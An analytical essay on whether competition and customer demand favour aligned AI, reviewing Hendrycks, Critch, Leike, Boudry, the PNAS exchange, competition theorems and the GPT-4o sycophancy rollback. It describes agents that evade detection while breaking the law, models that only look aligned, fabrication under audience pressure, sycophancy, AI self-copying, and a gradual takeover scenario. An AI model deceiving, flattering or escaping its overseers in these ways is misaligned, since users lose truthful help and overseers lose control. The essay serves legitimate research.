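# Does market demand for controllable AI make the alignment tax negative?

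## Why competition is said to favour misaligned AI

An AI system is aligned to the degree that it tries to do what the people it acts for want. Aligning a system takes money and time, and sometimes reduces its performance. Researchers call this extra burden, compared with an unaligned alternative, the alignment tax. Competition between AI developers may drive out the firms that bear it. Alternatively, customers may want controllable systems, ones they can direct, correct and stop, so much that alignment earns a developer more than it costs. The tax would then be negative.

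The pessimistic view has two well-known versions. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch presented his as a story about an economy that gradually stops needing people. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, based his on evolutionary biology. Neither version requires a malicious machine or a developer who wants to do harm.

### Selection among AI systems

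*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: variation (individuals differ in their traits), retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). These conditions do not require genes, and languages, car designs and scientific theories also meet them. AI systems will vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from an AI agent and will adapt general models to their own needs. Retention requires only some resemblance between versions, which developers provide by building new models out of old ones: they copy code, reuse architectures and training data, or train one system to imitate another. Fitness will differ because buyers adopt some systems and ignore others,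 and rivals imitate the ones that sell.

One of his own illustrations sits awkwardly with the conclusion he draws. Web browsers evolved in just this way, and Internet Explorer lost its place because users found it slow, unstable and open to security threats. Selection there favoured what users wanted, security included. Hendrycks grants that useful traits help a product spread. His worry is about other traits that also help, and he calls these selfish: they propagate a system's design at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Imagine two agents, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a firm's daily operations that switching it off would be painful. The firm is much more likely to switch off the first, so the second persists and its design gets copied. (An agent that merely seems useful may spread as well.)

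His main example concerns the rules under which firms let their agents work. A careful company tells its agent "don't break the law", while a less careful one says "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and a few things more. The two usually behave identically, but occasionally breaking the law unnoticed would pay, and then the second agent earns money that the first can't. Over many years and across many firms, the agents with weaker constraints come to dominate. The reasoning is sound in that a wider choice of actions can't lower the best available profit, but it assumes that the agent judges well when it will get caught, that penalties are small or rare, and that customers don't mind hiring such an agent.

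The company chose the weaker rule and its agent obeys it, so by the definition above the agent is well aligned with its operator. The example shows that competition can reward harm to people outside the company, but it doesn't show that competition rewards systems that disobey their owners.

Hendrycks adds a further step to explain disobedience. In his scenario, people at first check what their agents produce, but the checks cost money, and firms drop them after months without a correction. Instructions grow vaguer, from detailed descriptions of an advertisement to "generate a new marketing campaign". Firms give the agents access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire so that they can carry out such open-ended work. Any company that holds back loses ground to competitors. Eventually, the operators no longer know how their agents reach their results,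 and they reward whatever appears to work.

Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that this has begun. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that replaced such programs learn for themselves and do far more, but are opaque even to their makers. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because they were competing on performance. Hendrycks also concedes that there are economic incentives to make models safer, which matters a good deal for the case against him, but says they "are being outweighed by the desire for performance". He gives no figures for either. The history he cites is also mostly about transparency, which does not in itself make a system better at doing what its user wants, and an opaque model may be quite good at that.

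Boudry and Friederich (2025) object in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development resembles domestication, because people do the selecting, as breeders do with livestock. Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix, where he writes that the people nominally in charge mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so calling their choices artificial selection changes little. His answer depends on whether he is right about what competition rewards.

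### The sign of a covariance

A formula from evolutionary theory, the Price equation, makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. The part of it that describes selection reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how aligned a system is, z̄ is the average of z over all systems in use, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. A system's fitness w is the number of successors it leaves, counting copies, later versions and imitations, and w̄ is average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and alignment, which is positive if more aligned systems tend to leave more successors and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

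Suppose two AI designs start with equal market shares and score 0.8 and 0.4 for alignment, an average of 0.6. If each copy of the first leaves three successors and each copy of the second leaves one, average fitness is 2 and the covariance between fitness and alignment is 0.2. Average alignment therefore rises by 0.2/2 = 0.1, to 0.7. If the growth rates were swapped, it would fall to 0.5.

The full equation has a second term, for changes between parent and offspring. A developer who makes each new model more aligned than the last raises average alignment through this term, even if alignment has no effect on market success. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself. The dispute is over the sign of the covariance between market success and alignment. Hendrycks thinks it is negative or will become so, while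 those who believe in a negative alignment tax think it is positive. Lewontin's conditions can't settle this, because they hold in either case. The stricter version in Hendrycks's appendix also requires that the trait help cause the success. If the richest laboratory merely happened to sell the most aligned model, that would not be selection for alignment.

A small experiment shows how much the sign of the alignment tax can depend on what buyers pay for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of twenty language-model agents work on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong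 answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free, but the agent paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) it wrote. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

In the market where errors cost money, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the one where words cost money, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, and answers became roughly half as long. An agent in that second market that wrote 309 tokens, the starting average, lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth. The market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy, but agents that write out their working get more sums right, so selection for short answers also lowered accuracy. The agents were not told the payment rule and got no feedback, so they could not have been acting strategically.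 In a third population, where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy if anything drifted upwards.

The result concerns accuracy at sums, not alignment, and few real customers would pay for an answer whether it was right or wrong. Still, it describes a mechanism that both sides' arguments need. If buyers don't pay for alignment directly, competition favours it only when it comes with something they do pay for. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, assume that a system's controllability instead trades off against its usefulness. Their reason, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research (2026), in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which also helps a system deceive people and escape. This is an argument from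 biology, and the reply to Boudry doesn't measure the trade-off in AI products.

A positive covariance also requires that the reward for alignment go to the aligned system in particular. This is the central point of Lo and Zhao (2026), *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which presents a mathematical model in which AI lineages compete while people decide which of them to help. If an aligned system makes people generally richer and they spend the proceeds on every AI system alike, its rivals gain as much as it does without using resources on alignment, so alignment loses. Alignment can win if, after a failure that hits a whole lineage at once, people preferentially restore the systems that served them well, because alignment then works as a kind of insurance. In the model, this stops working if people too often can't tell which systems were aligned, or if systems can recover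 without human help. Lo and Zhao assume from the outset that alignment uses up resources a system could have used to replicate, so they start with a positive tax and examine what could outweigh it.

### The Production Web

Critch (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* without appealing to biology. In his best-known scenario, the Production Web, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing firms turn it into effective management software. The software reads a company's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can run their staff directly. Companies that adopt it outperform their competitors, which then have to adopt it too, and even some chief executives hand over their jobs.

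The most automated companies make deals faster than anyone else, so they increasingly do business with one another. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities form a network with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, and the network eventually needs nothing from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left on generous terms.

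Loosely speaking, each company aims to maximise production in its industry, but its behaviour is actually determined by a large, opaque set of parameters that its makers tuned for productive business practices during the early boom. Goods become very cheap. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to their own digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. The courts are little help, since competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are better off than ever. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing something incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and people depend on them too much for basic needs, for anyone to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

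Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, until the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches the same result whichever people or machines carry out the steps. Competitive pressure to produce drives this process, and no single agent intends the outcome. He therefore thinks that aligning one system or shutting down one company would not be enough, though he considers making individual agents care about human survival valuable and probably also necessary.

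The story is awkward for optimists about market demand because customers are happy for most of it, since they want cheap goods and get them. But the story has weak points. A reader who otherwise admired the post objected in a comment that Critch has companies always adopt the most efficient arrangement available, when large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can revolt. The story also depends on the boards continuing to run software whose real aims they can't make out. Critch later argued with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about whether well-aligned management software would have stopped the chain of events at that point.

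### What alignment costs

The larger the alignment tax, the stronger the competitive pressure against alignment. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximal tax, alignment destroys all performance, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, the real tax probably lies somewhere in between. A negative tax would fall outside this range, beyond the no-tax extreme.

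Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the winter of 2022–23, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned model it came from. Leike proposes to measure it by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one, so a model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 per cent. A development tax consists of the researchers' time, the computing and the payments to human raters that alignment requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a newly trained model is aligned enough to sell.

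Most of his examples come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method at the time. After its initial training, a language model continues text, whether or not that helps anyone. Developers collect typical user requests, have people write good answers to some of them, and train the model on these examples. The model then produces several answers to each request, people mark which they prefer, and the developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. Finally, the reward model scores the first model's answers, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score well. Human evaluators check the result. Throughout, the method measures what people want only through what they approve of when they see it.

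Leike roughly guessed that this work had added 5 to 20 per cent to the cost of developing GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and that most of the added cost would be about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The first round took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do it in three months because it had data and code to reuse.

He had no doubt that such taxes make a model less competitive. Customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers easily, and he thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he added that the products differed in other ways.

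Yet the same post contains the best early evidence for the other side. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, at first did somewhat worse on standard tests of question answering and translation, but the developers reversed most of the decline by mixing in some of the original training text. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to models of similar size without this training. In human evaluations, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) even beat a GPT-3 with 175 billion that was given a few worked examples. Leike concluded that, on usability, the performance tax was significantly negative for most purposes. He left refusals and content restrictions out of that comparison, and those may well drive customers away. He also doubted that the advantage would last, because RLHF relies on people who can judge the answers, and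 more capable models would take on work that people struggle to evaluate.

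## The case that customers select for alignment

OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT because it did what they asked. Optimists generalise from such cases. They argue that a system that ignores instructions or behaves unpredictably is a bad product, so a firm that sells one should lose business to a firm that doesn't. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the economics of AI, holds a version of this view and expects consumer preferences to shape the values of AI systems.

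### Breeding for docility

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich respond to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that so do both wild animals, where selection is blind, and livestock, where a breeder decides which animals reproduce. They argue that only blind selection reliably favours selfishness, so Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection, while the definition he starts from also includes breeding.

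Boudry and Friederich's counterexample is the dog. Breeders selected many breeds for obedience and low aggression, and they often killed animals that attacked people or kept them from breeding. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs and got them, so the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. (House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates.) By this test, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build and release. GPT-5 did not come about through GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. Other things being equal, they expect developers to reject systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance.

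This is a good reply to the claim that selection as such breeds selfishness. It leaves open whether market success and alignment go together, because a breeder can want almost anything. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army that selects AI weapons for lethality fully controls their reproduction, and the American Bully XL is a domesticated breed that is sometimes a danger to its owners. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, blind selection would take over and could well produce systems that resist being switched off.

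The argument therefore needs evidence that markets in particular select for the traits people want. Boudry and Friederich offer two precedents. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, who cared a great deal about safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear energy became one of the safest sources of power per unit of energy, even counting the accidents, although early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

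Aviation is a better precedent for customer demand than nuclear power, though regulators also played a large part in making flying safer. Passengers bear the harm themselves, and crashes are widely reported. Nuclear power hardly supports the argument, because households that buy electricity don't usually choose the reactor. The pressure for safety must therefore have come mostly from governments. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think the safety rules have become excessive and held the industry back. If so, nuclear safety carried a substantial positive tax, which operators paid because the law required it.

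The philosophers' own conclusion is conditional: competition need not erode safety if consumer preferences, regulation and liability push the other way. They also see two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. Reactors have specific, well-understood failure modes, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can fail or invite misuse in countless ways. Deep learning systems are also opaque, though Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. (Their crops did occasionally turn poisonous.)

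### The exchange in PNAS

A paper on "evolvable AI" by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, makes nearly the same distinction. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception appeared there without anyone selecting for them.

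Müller and his co-authors think that AI development is gradually moving towards the ecosystem. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, in which the more successful versions become parents of the next. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which versions succeed.

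The PNAS paper next objects that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors decide what spreads. Boudry answers that having many breeders is different from having none. Countless medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central programme, and their differing tastes made it less likely that everything would evolve in one direction. The PNAS paper adds that a firm may select for docility while a downstream platform selects for engagement or for getting past filters, and that markets can reward speed of release over safety. Boudry accepts this, but he compares such products to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible, and says that the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

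The example of cigarettes supports his thesis about evolution but weakens the thesis about markets. Cigarettes are a completely domesticated product, yet they killed many of the customers who bought them for generations. So even when people control what gets reproduced and buyers choose freely, the result may not be good even for the buyers.

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a letter in July 2026, with a short reply by Müller and colleagues. They argue that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by outward behaviour, which limits how well tests can rule out rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or exploited security holes to do so. These experiments matter because the domestication argument assumes that people control the copying.

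In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also selected for outward traits. He thinks today's language models have no drives of their own and only reproduce the appearance of deception. In the earlier essay, he pointed to chess programs, which people have selected for playing strength for decades and which now far outclass any grandmaster without having become harder to control. But a chess program can only propose moves, so this record is weak evidence about agents that write code and operate other machines.

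The two sides agree more on policy than on predictions. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the PNAS authors want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. In a second letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem but object that regulators can't apply it until someone defines measurable thresholds. Similarly, customers' preferences can shape AI systems only while sales determine which systems get copied.

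### Whether alignment has paid

Products provide more direct evidence than dogs do. The original InstructGPT paper, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), shows that making the model more useful took little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT with human feedback took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for the initial training of GPT-3. That is less than 2 per cent, though it leaves out the work of staff and human raters.

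*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, builds on another result from Anthropic. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF made smaller models worse at some tasks but improved models above roughly 10 billion parameters. They also combined RLHF with training in coding or summarisation without making the model worse at that skill or less aligned. They argued that behaving in an aligned way is one more skill, and that large models can learn many skills without forgetting the others. On this account, the tax should fall as models grow, at least for the kind of alignment that RLHF provides.

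AE Studio argues that the leading laboratories all adopted RLHF, including some that seemed to care little about alignment, probably because a chatbot without it couldn't compete. It concludes that a safety technique that also improves the product can spread even if no law requires it and developers don't care about safety. The ideal technique would remove the existential risk and improve performance so much that every developer would have to adopt it to compete. AE Studio doesn't claim that anyone has found such a technique, and it says that RLHF probably won't scale.

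Readers of the post raised two serious objections. The first was that RLHF rewards answers both for being helpful and for being harmless. If raters rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be more useful to many customers, who already complain about refusals. Training for helpfulness would then produce the profit, and training for harmlessness would reduce it. AE Studio replied that the difference between GPT-4 and its untuned base model goes far beyond whether it uses rude words. That is true, but it doesn't show that refusals bring in at least as much money as they lose.

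The second objection is that people use "alignment tax" for two different quantities: the average effect of alignment work on a system's usefulness, and how much harder it is to build a safe AI powerful enough to transform the world than a dangerous one. Alignment work can make systems more useful on average while the safe system remains harder to build. Suppose the first $10 million a firm spends on alignment brings in $20 million in extra sales, but making a very powerful system safe takes another $50 million that brings in nothing. Competition will push every firm to spend the first $10 million and discourage it from spending the other $50 million. AE Studio conceded the distinction in its reply and said this was why it wanted people to look for techniques that close the gap.

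Later evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied models trained to reason at length before they answer. Further training taught these models to refuse harmful requests but made them worse at reasoning. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given developers strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and notes that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. We would expect rising scores if the tax were negative, but also if developers were accepting a positive tax out of conviction or fear of regulation.

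Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told *WIRED* in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. She said that customers want models to be reliable as well as capable, and that nobody asks for a less safe product. She likened Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a car maker's crash tests. She has also acknowledged a tension between safety and the pace of deployment. Amodei knows what business customers ask for, but her company sells itself on safety and gains if buyers believe her. Nobody asks for less safety when everything else is equal, so her observation doesn't show how much speed, ability or money customers would give up to get more of it. The size and sign of the alignment tax depend on that amount.

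### When no provider is aligned

The arguments so far depend on at least some firms selling aligned systems. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can sometimes do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, even though every provider pursues its own goals.

In their model, a user must choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts that she doesn't know but the AI models have information about. Each provider has preferences about what she does. The providers first commit to how their models will converse, which represents training and releasing a model. The user then consults them all and acts on what she has learned. Write u(a, y) for her payoff from action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for the payoff of provider i. The theorem requires weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant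 c such that for every action and every state of the facts:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the providers' interests must match the user's interests to within a small error ε. For example, suppose each drug company offers doctors a diagnostic model that favours good treatment but also the company's own drugs. One company gains a prescription only when another loses it, so if all the relevant companies take part, their biases cancel out and the average of their interests matches the doctor's.

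A courtroom example with two providers shows why competition matters. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer both know the truth, and everyone's payoffs are as follows.

| Case | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty, convicted | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Guilty, acquitted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent, convicted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
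| Innocent, acquitted | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge wants correct verdicts, the prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence always prefers an acquittal. Yet in every row the judge's payoff is the sum of the other two, so the condition holds exactly, apart from a change of scale, which doesn't affect the result.

Suppose first that each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge who knows only the odds will convict. The defence says "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when the defendant is guilty. A judge who hears "innocent" then faces even odds and acquits, because ties go to the defendant. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 for always deciding correctly.

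This can't last once the lawyers take account of each other. The prosecutor now wins a conviction in only a third of cases, for an average payoff of 2/3. He could raise that to 4/3 by revealing the truth, which would get every guilty defendant convicted. The defence's payoff would drop from 1 to 2/3, but the defence can't hide what the prosecutor has disclosed.

The general proof works the same way. If the user is doing worse than she could with an aligned model, the weighted sum of the providers' payoffs is also lower than it would be with that model's help. So at least one provider would gain by offering that help. In a Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the user must therefore come within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, she loses at most 0.1. The result also requires that she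 respond the same way whichever provider switches, which holds if a single model could tell her the best action.

To test how easily the condition might hold, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate films under 100 differently worded prompts and compared its ratings with people's average ratings. The best weighted mix of the prompts' ratings had an error more than 70 per cent lower than that of the best single prompt. A plain average did worse than the best single prompt, so the weights matter. The experiment did not test whether real firms behave like the lawyers.

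Competition removes only the biases on which providers differ. If all the drug companies would rather a doctor prescribed something than nothing, no choice of weights cancels out that preference. AI developers may also share interests, such as having people rely heavily on AI. The theorem also relies on the strong assumption that the user knows how each model behaves and draws the correct inferences from everything she hears.

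*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things, as in real markets, with each user now picking a single provider. If providers can tailor their models to each user, a similar condition protects everyone, because a provider that sees one user badly served can win her over with a better offer without changing its dealings with the others. If every user gets the same model, as with open weights or anonymous access, the guarantee can fail completely. In one of the paper's examples, each of two providers would like to inform one user but wants even more to keep the other uninformed. With a single model for both users, each provider prefers to tell nobody anything, and neither can gain by changing its approach.

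A new user can also make an existing user worse off. In another example, a provider tells its only user the truth and she earns the maximum payoff of 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider would rather keep ignorant. Since both use the same model, the provider stops informing either of them, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalised models, she would have kept her guarantee. Collina and colleagues find that users of a shared model can be protected if each provider's interests are a mix of its users' interests, but this stricter condition fitted survey data on opinions less well.

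All of these guarantees are for users. The judge gets the best verdicts by the judge's own standard, and the defendant has no payoff in the model.

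## Whether buyers can tell alignment from its appearance

Customers of AI companies know much less about the systems they choose between than the judge in the courtroom model knows about the lawyers. They decide what to buy based on the answers, finished work and occasional failures they see. If a misaligned system looks like an aligned one in ordinary use, customers can't favour the aligned one, even if they want to.

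Hendrycks lists traits that could help an AI design spread, including being useful to the user and only appearing useful. He explains that developers mean to reward a model for telling the truth during training, but the people who rate its answers can reward only what they believe to be true. A model that knows more than its raters may therefore score better if it tells them what they expect to hear, or leaves out something important but inconvenient. Hendrycks warns that this could encourage sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Buyers who can't check the answers will make the same mistake as the raters when they choose a product.

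### Fixing what blocks a sale

In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues that commercial pressure will favour real alignment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner thinks the "binding constraint" on deploying it could well be the developer's ability to align it, so scalable alignment methods, which still work when a system is more capable than the people checking it, might be worth a lot of money. He doubts that society would let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, so the company would have to convince people that its alignment method worked.

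The usual reply is that firms will fix only what blocks sales. A chatbot that threatens its users loses customers, so its maker pays to fix it. A system that behaves well whenever people can check it, but might misbehave when they can't, still sells, so firms earn nothing from research on that problem. They spend instead on methods like RLHF, which visibly improve their products. The success of these methods may even persuade a firm that it has solved the harder problem too.

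Aschenbrenner's argument still partly holds, because he relies on governments and public opinion as well as customers, and regulators can demand stricter tests than any customer would run. But then the pressure comes mostly from regulation, and its effect depends on the quality of the tests. Having to convince people that its system is safe gives a developer a reason to make it safe, but if the tests are weak, the developer can pass them by only making the system look safe.

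### An invented market

In an example with invented numbers, three AI products each start with a third of the market. The first is aligned, and its sales grow by a factor of 1.2 every round. The second is misaligned but looks aligned, and its sales grow by a factor of 1.3 because it cuts a corner that customers don't notice. The third is visibly misaligned, and its sales halve every round.

| Round | Aligned | Misaligned but looks aligned | Visibly misaligned | Everything that looks aligned |
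|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 40% | 43% | 17% | 83% |
| 3 | 43% | 54% | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 31% | 69% | under 0.1% | nearly 100% |

As the optimists would expect, customers abandon the worst product and the aligned one gains share for three rounds, but it loses share from the fourth round on. A product gains share only while it grows faster than the market average, and that average rises from 1.0 in the first round to 1.23 in the fourth as the worst product disappears. The covariance between market success and alignment in the Price equation therefore changes from positive to negative, although the products and customers have not changed. Anyone who judged by appearances would see steady improvement throughout.

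The result assumes that the hidden fault helps the second product grow and that customers never discover it. If cutting corners gave no advantage, both products would grow at the same rate and end up with half the market each. Exposure makes a bigger difference. If customers discovered the fault in just one of the ten rounds and halved their purchases of the second product in that round, it would finish with 46 per cent of the market and the aligned product with 54. So even fairly rare scandals can give aligned products the advantage, provided that the damage done before each one is tolerable.

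### Competing for an audience

Experiments can test whether such faults are profitable. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. Under instructions to stay truthful, the models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

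For each item, a model wrote two versions. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning behind it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict each audience member's comments on both versions. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the messages against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles.

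The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and fault | Model | Gain | Messages with fault, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
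| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for success Moloch's bargain. Their abstract reports a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, but that is a rise from only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The pattern also isn't uniform, since Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but hardly sold better.

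El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, but disinformation in the elections task did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. They compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so it's hard to say how much of the dishonesty came from the audience's choices. Training on randomly picked pitches might also have made the models somewhat less accurate.

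A simulated audience can't show whether real customers would discover that a seller's claims were made up. In one sales pitch, a trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone. The simulated buyers only read the pitch, whereas a real buyer could inspect the case and, if it wasn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications.

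They also tested one trained model on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This is close to the simulated result, so the pitches do appeal to real readers. The experiment supports the assumption that a hidden fault can be profitable at the moment of sale. But these readers never received the products, so it doesn't show how long the fault would stay hidden.

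### Flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI ran into this problem in late April 2025, after updating GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that the company believes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers.

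OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, though none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test against the old version, the small number of users given the new one seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

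An A/B test is a small market, and users in this one favoured the version that was worse by OpenAI's own standard. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those it wanted.

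However, OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. Optimists can fairly cite this as a case where a company fixed misalignment without being legally required to, although the fault was unusually easy to spot.

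Milder sycophancy seems to have attracted much less attention. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. According to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

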